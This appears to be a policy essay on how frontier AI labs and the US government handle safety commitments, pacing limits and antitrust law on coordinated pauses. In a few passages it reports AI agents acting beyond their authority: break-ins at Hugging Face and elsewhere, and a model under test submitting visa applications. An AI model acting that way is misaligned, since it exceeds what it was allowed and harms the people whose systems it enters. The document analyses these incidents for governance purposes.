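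*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. By early December, the labs had not announced its launch or said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

The plan leaves out the legal backing that gives FINRA its power. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. FINRA can fine or expel a member, and an expelled firm generally cannot go on trading with the public. An AI lab that left a purely private authority could keep developing and selling models, and would lose only whatever membership had added to its reputation.

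The labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The authority is a weaker version of that proposal.

The proposed incident reporting could be useful even without penalties. A lab that hears about a rival's faulty test environment can check its own, so labs gain by exchanging reports. Responsible Care likewise seems to have reduced accidents, which cost its members money, but not pollution, which mostly harmed others. Testing a model before release is more like controlling pollution, because it delays a lab while its competitors are selling their products.

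Another weakness is that only three companies are known to be planning the authority, although Meta, SpaceX and companies in China also develop advanced models. By contrast, nearly every important firm belonged to the aircraft pool and INPO.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed a safety agreement: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. The document is also known as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

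Each company promised to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (how far they behave as their developers intend). The staff in charge must have enough authority to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. The companies also agreed to outside evaluation and to reviews by an independent board committee. The government announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quoted a comparison with a constitution.

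The White House then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to oversee the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Trump had left the Federal Trade Commission off a list of agencies that could pursue misuse of AI. But on 4 October he named the commission's chairman as one of the force's leaders, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or break antitrust law.

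The force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It first acted after an incident in which, according to the State Department, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The force told the labs to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

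The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force met the signatories and the White House published these deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

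The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls must keep models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways", a direct response to the break-ins. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

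The deadlines require a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to check. The company writes those standards itself and chooses the auditor, who will want to keep the contract. The American chemical industry also let each company set its own goals when it made audits compulsory in 2005, and researchers found no effect on emissions.

The AI auditors might do better if their reports reached the task force or the public. They could also compare the six companies' standards and show which were weakest. The published commitments require neither.

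Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six signatories, although Microsoft helped to found the Frontier Model Forum and let the government test its models. Nvidia signed, though it is best known for selling the chips on which other companies train their models.

### Who can punish a company that breaks its word?

The table lists the main commitments as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out the August framework because the administration has not published its terms.

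| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Done so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development (12 September) | Nobody; leaders of four labs support the idea | Nobody | Criticism | Proposals, but no common limit |
| Embedded outside evaluators (12 September) | Anthropic, and OpenAI by its promise to follow | The evaluators | Criticism | METR's assessment of Anthropic's research and its investigation of the OpenAI break-in |
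| OpenAI's training pause and delayed model (26 and 28 September) | OpenAI | OpenAI | Criticism | OpenAI has since released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, if they launch it | Auditors whom it would certify | Not yet decided | No launch announced |
| White House accord (29 September) | Six companies | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees | No formal penalty | Task force formed and deadlines set |

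Criticism matters to these companies because they sell to businesses and governments that care about security, and they compete for researchers, many of whom signed the July petition. But criticism can only deter conduct that people can see, and the public may lose interest before a company is tempted to break its word.

Courts can impose larger costs. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in September that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

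Such lawsuits concern harm that a company has already done, so they give every lab a reason to keep its agents under control, whether or not it has signed anything. They support the security promises much better than the promises on pace, because a company that develops models quickly without breaking into anyone's computers has injured nobody who could sue.

### What would a limit on pace measure?

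Amodei's essay called for common safety standards and for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". It also described several agreements that governments might make. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global body, would be harder to reach. The hardest would set a speed limit on AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compared this limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

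Inspectors can count missiles. Progress in AI is harder to count, and the labs have not agreed on what to measure.

The simplest thing to limit is computing power, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But suppose the labs cap the computing used to train each model, and better methods then make each unit of computing three times as productive in a year. A model trained at the cap a year later would be as capable as one that needed three times as much computing under the old methods. The labs would all have kept the agreement without slowing down much.

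OpenAI has instead proposed common limits on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. For one piece of text it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, and researchers average it over a large amount of text. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 25 percent has a loss of about 1.39, and one that gives it 30 percent has a loss of about 1.20. Because better prediction lowers the loss, a limit would be a floor below which no lab would train.

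The limit is attractive because loss falls whether a lab improves its model with more computing, better data or better algorithms, so a lab could not escape it by becoming more efficient. But the limit covers only pretraining. A lab could stop at the floor and then make the model much more capable through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so all the labs would have to use the same test. Otherwise, a lab could make its model look weaker by testing it on harder material.

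Any of these measures would also need a starting point. The banks in Hungary gained from a date that let them withdraw money they had recently put in. Labs that expected a limit based on their position on a certain date would want to be as far ahead as possible by then, so they might speed up first.

Rivals cannot see a lab's training runs, but an evaluator inside the company might. Embedded evaluators could therefore prove more useful for pacing than for the safety practices they were meant to cover, if they are allowed to tell other labs whether a company has kept within the limit. No lab is known to have agreed to that. Antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can agree about how fast they work.

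### New models, share sales and China

The labs have kept releasing models while they discuss pacing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by that month, and Google's Gemini 4 is available. No lab broke a promise by releasing these models, because none had agreed to stop or to keep below a limit. The labs may also have done much of the training before September, but customers and rivals have seen little sign of a slowdown.

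Planned share sales add to the pressure. Anthropic published a prospectus for its first public sale in September, and investors who buy shares in a fast-growing company expect it to keep growing. OpenAI's postponement eased this pressure only for 2026. But a public company must tell investors about serious risks and can be sued if it misleads them. Share sales could therefore make some of the labs' disclosures more reliable, while also making it more expensive to slow down.

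Two of the accord's signatories, Meta and Nvidia, have not supported pacing. Both could join because the accord does not limit anyone's pace. Meta's leaders did not endorse Amodei's essay on 12 September, and the company is not one of the three planning the standards authority. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" and said that predictions of human extinction had no scientific basis. A slowdown would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Huang nevertheless appeared with the other chief executives on 29 September and said that developers were "moving together as one".

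Meta's position is the more serious problem for the others. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX slowed down and Meta did not, Meta could catch up. Each of the four would then have a strong reason to abandon the agreement.

Chinese companies present the same problem on a larger scale, and Amodei accepts that this limits pacing, because American labs could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese rivals allows. If the lead were six months and American labs slowed to three-quarters of their rivals' speed, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear after two years. A smaller slowdown would last longer but leave less extra time for safety work.

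On the day the essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the call for pacing would look like "another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI's training pause was a partial answer. But the challenge assumes that a company that wants labs to slow down together should be willing to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab may sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to go first.

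### Can the labs police themselves?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs rules but objected to the biggest companies writing them. The concern is reasonable, since a standards authority could require tests that only large companies can afford. The three labs could partly address this by giving smaller developers and independent experts seats on the authority's board.

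Other critics think private rules are too weak, whoever writes them. Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs. Pascal argues that the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

Some evidence from inside OpenAI supports the critics. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company ignored them. If that is right, a well-informed team inside the company was not enough. The accord's internal teams will need the authority to delay a model and a board member who wants to hear from them.

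The labs answer that they asked for government oversight first and that waiting for it would be worse. Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start and said it would not be the only step. Hassabis's argument for industry funding is also a practical reply, because a public agency might struggle to pay for the experts and computing power that testing requires.

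The reply is somewhat persuasive while Congress is deadlocked. Trump opposed federal legislation when the accord was signed, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called agreement on a law "elusive". But the labs' willingness to accept oversight is untested, since no government has yet offered them the body they asked for.

Some people prefer self-regulation with more independent people in charge. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, but not a regulator that the White House controls. Londono (2026), in a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves important questions open. Both would limit politicians'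 role, which protects the rules from a change of president but leaves out the threat that has made INPO's inspections effective.

Britain's government has offered expertise without that threat. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute proposes to help developers agree on good practice that could later become formal technical standards. It does not want to impose requirements itself.

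When the six companies signed the accord, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force would let the government punish the companies for breaking their promises to it, but those promises would still cover only security and oversight, not the pace of development.

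## Whether antitrust law lets AI labs keep a safety agreement

American antitrust law probably lets AI labs warn one another about threats and write common testing standards. An agreement to pause or limit the speed of AI development is much more likely to be illegal. Terms that would help a pause last, such as inspections and penalties, would also make it easier to challenge in court. Four customers have already sued the labs whose leaders endorsed slower development in September 2026.

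### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts use two tests to decide which are unlawful.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal "per se", meaning whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

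Judges sometimes weigh the effects of a limit on output instead of condemning it outright. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of college sport, where teams cannot play without agreeing on some rules. The Supreme Court weighed the effects of the colleges' limits on televised football but still struck them down.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A lab therefore cannot rely on a friendly administration in Washington to protect it from a lawsuit.

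Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab does not violate it by deciding on its own to stop training a model, as OpenAI did in September. Courts have also refused to treat rivals as conspirators merely because they watch and follow one another.

### Sharing warnings and writing standards

Labs can exchange accident reports, methods for keeping models under control, and safety test results. Felstead thinks such exchanges are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns and that most would survive if a court weighed them. The risk comes from sharing commercial details, since a lab that tests a rival's unreleased model may learn its release date and how good it is.

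In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on publicly released ones. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have been the reason for this limit.

Shared testing standards already have some antitrust protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must consider how a standards organisation's work affects competition, and cannot treat that work as automatically illegal. An organisation that notifies the government can also limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might qualify, depending on how they set it up.

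INPO and the Bangladesh Accord have maintained strict safety standards without a known antitrust exemption, but neither sets how much electricity or clothing its members sell.

### How a pause becomes an agreement to limit output

Labs that agree to pause promise one another not to develop or release certain products, which looks like a limit on output. A common speed limit raises the same concern, because it would cap how good each lab's product could become. The legal risk depends on the agreement's design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways to organise a pause after a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and Felstead has assessed each of them.

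| Version | What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the labs have made no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to test models, report failures to one another and stop until the danger is under control | High |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, and stops if its own or a rival's model fails | Lower than for a contract between labs, but one lab's failure still halts its rivals |
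| Legal requirement | Labs stop because the law orders them to | Little or none |

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work also help to prove an unlawful agreement. A plaintiff has to show that the labs agreed and what they agreed to, and a signed commitment shows both. Notices that a model has failed show that rivals told one another when to stop. Inspection records show that each lab checked whether the others complied, and a penalty shows that the labs had given up the freedom to compete.

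An informal understanding would be harder to prove, but it would also be harder to keep. The agreements that outlasted earlier emergencies had someone who could detect and punish a breach. Antitrust law therefore poses the greatest risk to the kind of pause most likely to last.

The same features could help the labs if a court were willing to weigh the agreement. An independent auditor and objective tests would suggest that the pause responded to a particular danger and was not a cover for a cartel. Felstead thinks they would give the labs a plausible but not certain argument for the rule of reason.

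### Safety as a defence

Even a court that weighed the agreement might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to poor engineering that endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous for their profession.

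The case for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar to the engineers' argument, since it rests on the claim that competition pushes labs to neglect safety. The labs could answer that the engineers banned competitive bidding on every project, dangerous or not, while a pause would begin only when a model failed a test. They could not defend a general speed limit this way, because it would apply to safe and dangerous models alike.

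Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the labs' customers. The second reason is weaker, because a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument. No court has yet ruled on whether the scale of the danger justifies different treatment.

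### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers too. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

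Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs say the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

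Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the labs went ahead anyway.

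The case has obvious weaknesses. The leaders endorsed an idea without agreeing on a limit, and all four labs could go on releasing models. Proving a loss will also be hard, because nobody knows how good the models would have been without the statements. Even so, the lawsuit shows that a lab can face a claim merely for publicly supporting a rival's proposal.

The damages could be large. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an unlawful pause made the service worth 5 percent less for six months. Each subscriber has lost $6, for a total of $60 million, and the labs would owe $180 million after the court tripled the damages. If a lab put the chance of losing at one in ten, the expected cost would be $18 million, plus legal fees. A lab that already doubts its rivals will keep to a pause may decide the agreement is not worth this risk.

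### Do the labs need an exemption?

Altman's position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds. He thought "the work of providing this confidence", meaning confidence that the labs were developing AI safely, could begin without one. The law probably supports him on testing, incident reports and outside evaluators. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that pacing does not mean stopping. OpenAI can lawfully slow down by itself, but promising its rivals to do so would need much more legal care.

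In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors who slow AI for safety reasons need special protection. Most rejected an exemption but welcomed official guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that exclude competitors. Another thought the labs had already shown they could not be trusted to protect the public, and preferred regulation.

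One contributor was more worried about existing law. If agencies or courts let safety excuse a loss of competition, other industries could ask for the same treatment for their own social goals. This contributor also thought the engineers' case might forbid such a trade-off, but still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance as technology changes.

The experts' confidence is most persuasive for agreements to share information and write standards. It is less persuasive for an agreement to pause, because the rule of reason helps the labs only if a court agrees to apply it.

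Other critics doubt the labs' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without one. A slowdown could benefit the labs by letting them spend less on computing while keeping their customers. But a lab that wanted only to collude would have little reason to announce its plans in an essay and ask the government for permission.

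### Official letters and new guidelines

A company can describe a planned project to the Department of Justice and ask how the department would respond, a procedure called a business review. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. The procedure suits a project with fixed terms, such as a system for exchanging accident reports. A pause would be harder to clear in advance, because the labs would probably have to change its terms as models improved and might need a new review each time.

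A letter also does not stop customers or state governments from suing, and a later administration can take a different view, as the aircraft makers found before the 1975 decree.

Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the labs have nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent waiver. The European Commission can still give companies informal guidance, as it did with its pandemic comfort letters, but that guidance does not change the law.

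New guidelines would help more companies at once. The Department of Justice and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into such collaboration, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

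The old guidelines would have done little for frontier labs. They offered "safety zones" to partners that together held no more than 20 percent of a market, or whose joint research had at least three independent rivals. If six labs could build the most advanced models and four of them worked together, only two rivals would be left. Felstead wants new guidelines to include a safe harbour for safety research and to explain when the agencies would weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it automatically.

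The agencies did something similar in 2014, when they issued a joint statement to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. Congress went further the next year and passed an antitrust exemption for this sharing.

### The exemptions before Congress

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act does not cover agreements to restrict the supply of a product, but Congress could amend it to do so. Felstead suggests allowing such agreements when they respond to a specific danger and are open, temporary and subject to review.

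Members of Congress have instead proposed a new exemption. The Senate measure that commentators attribute to Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is an amendment to the annual defence bill. Schiff submitted it for himself and Banks on 13 July 2026, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the first break-in. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) would let companies exchange information and help one another with listed dangers. These include weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models, and AI that escapes human control or improves itself. Companies could also coordinate a delay or limit on developing, training or releasing AI, under these conditions:

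- They must first tell the attorney general in writing which danger they are addressing and how far the limit goes.
- They must have safeguards against using shared information for other purposes.
- If someone sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that safety was their exclusive purpose, apart from an "insubstantial part".
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop them for acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

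The companies would have to give notice but not wait for approval, so they could act within days of finding a danger. The amendment has no expiry date and sets no maximum length for a pause. It would also exempt the notices from freedom of information requests, so customers might never learn why a model was late.

The protection is only a defence, so it would not prevent a lawsuit like the one filed in September, and the labs would have to prove their motives in court. A plaintiff could point to the money each lab saved by training fewer models. The wording also protects exchanges of "information or assistance" used to coordinate a delay, but it does not plainly say that the delay itself is lawful. The requirement to describe the proposed delay suggests that the drafters meant to cover the delay too.

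The exemption might cover inspectors whom one lab lends to another, because "assistance" includes staff. The amendment has no language on penalties, so a lab could not be sure it was allowed to fine a rival for resuming early. Without such a penalty, a pause might not hold.

In June, Bob Latta proposed a nearly identical exemption in the House, which would also require notice to the FTC (Latta (2026), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). A separate bill on antitrust law and sharing information about AI risks went to the House Judiciary Committee in July (Policy Soup (2026), *H.R. 9914*). On 17 September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued the next day, and the Chamber's experts were still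 debating the idea in November.

### What happened to the cybersecurity exemption

The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and ways to defend against them, without breaking antitrust law. The AI break-ins were cyberattacks, so labs could probably use this law to warn one another about some incidents, but it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

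Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress has since revived it with short extensions. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, refers to a handful. A stopgap bill in September 2026 extended the law from the end of that month to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December House leaders introduced another that would extend it to 19 March 2027.

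The Trump administration wants to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for several years. Business groups, including banks and utilities, want it extended until 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Like the senators who proposed the AI exemption, they hope to put the renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

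Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the cyber information-sharing law, insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His demand is the main obstacle to a long renewal and has little to do with competition. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027, which may end the standoff.

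It is unclear how the lapses affected sharing. Industry groups and federal officials warned that companies would share less if their protection ended, and a policy executive at the security firm Finite State called short renewals counterproductive (The IT Nerd (2026), *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). These are predictions, mostly from people who wanted the law renewed, rather than counts of the warnings companies exchanged. The antitrust exemption may have mattered less than the law's other protections against lawsuits, since the agencies had already offered reassurance on antitrust in 2014.

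Companies that share warnings can stop when their legal protection lapses and start again afterwards, losing only the warnings missed in between. An agreement to pause training is more fragile, because if its protection lapsed for even six weeks, each lab's lawyers might tell it to leave, and a lab that resumed training could gain a lead its rivals could not close. The pause could also weaken before the lapse if labs knew when the protection would expire. The Senate and House amendments avoid these problems by having no expiry date, but that makes the exemption harder to correct if companies abuse it.

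### A legal duty to stop

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that requires labs to stop developing a model once it reaches a defined level of danger. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also cover companies that had refused to join a voluntary pause, and a regulator could punish breaches so that rivals wouldn't have to.

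Government encouragement would not have the same effect. The consumers who sued the labs argue that no agency had compelled their conduct, and the White House accord that followed is voluntary.

Felstead also thinks a legal duty is the least likely remedy in the near term. Congress would have to decide which abilities are too dangerous, how to test for them and who could let work resume. An American law would not bind Chinese labs. Until Congress acts, American labs can either slow down individually or make a binding agreement that they might have to defend in court.
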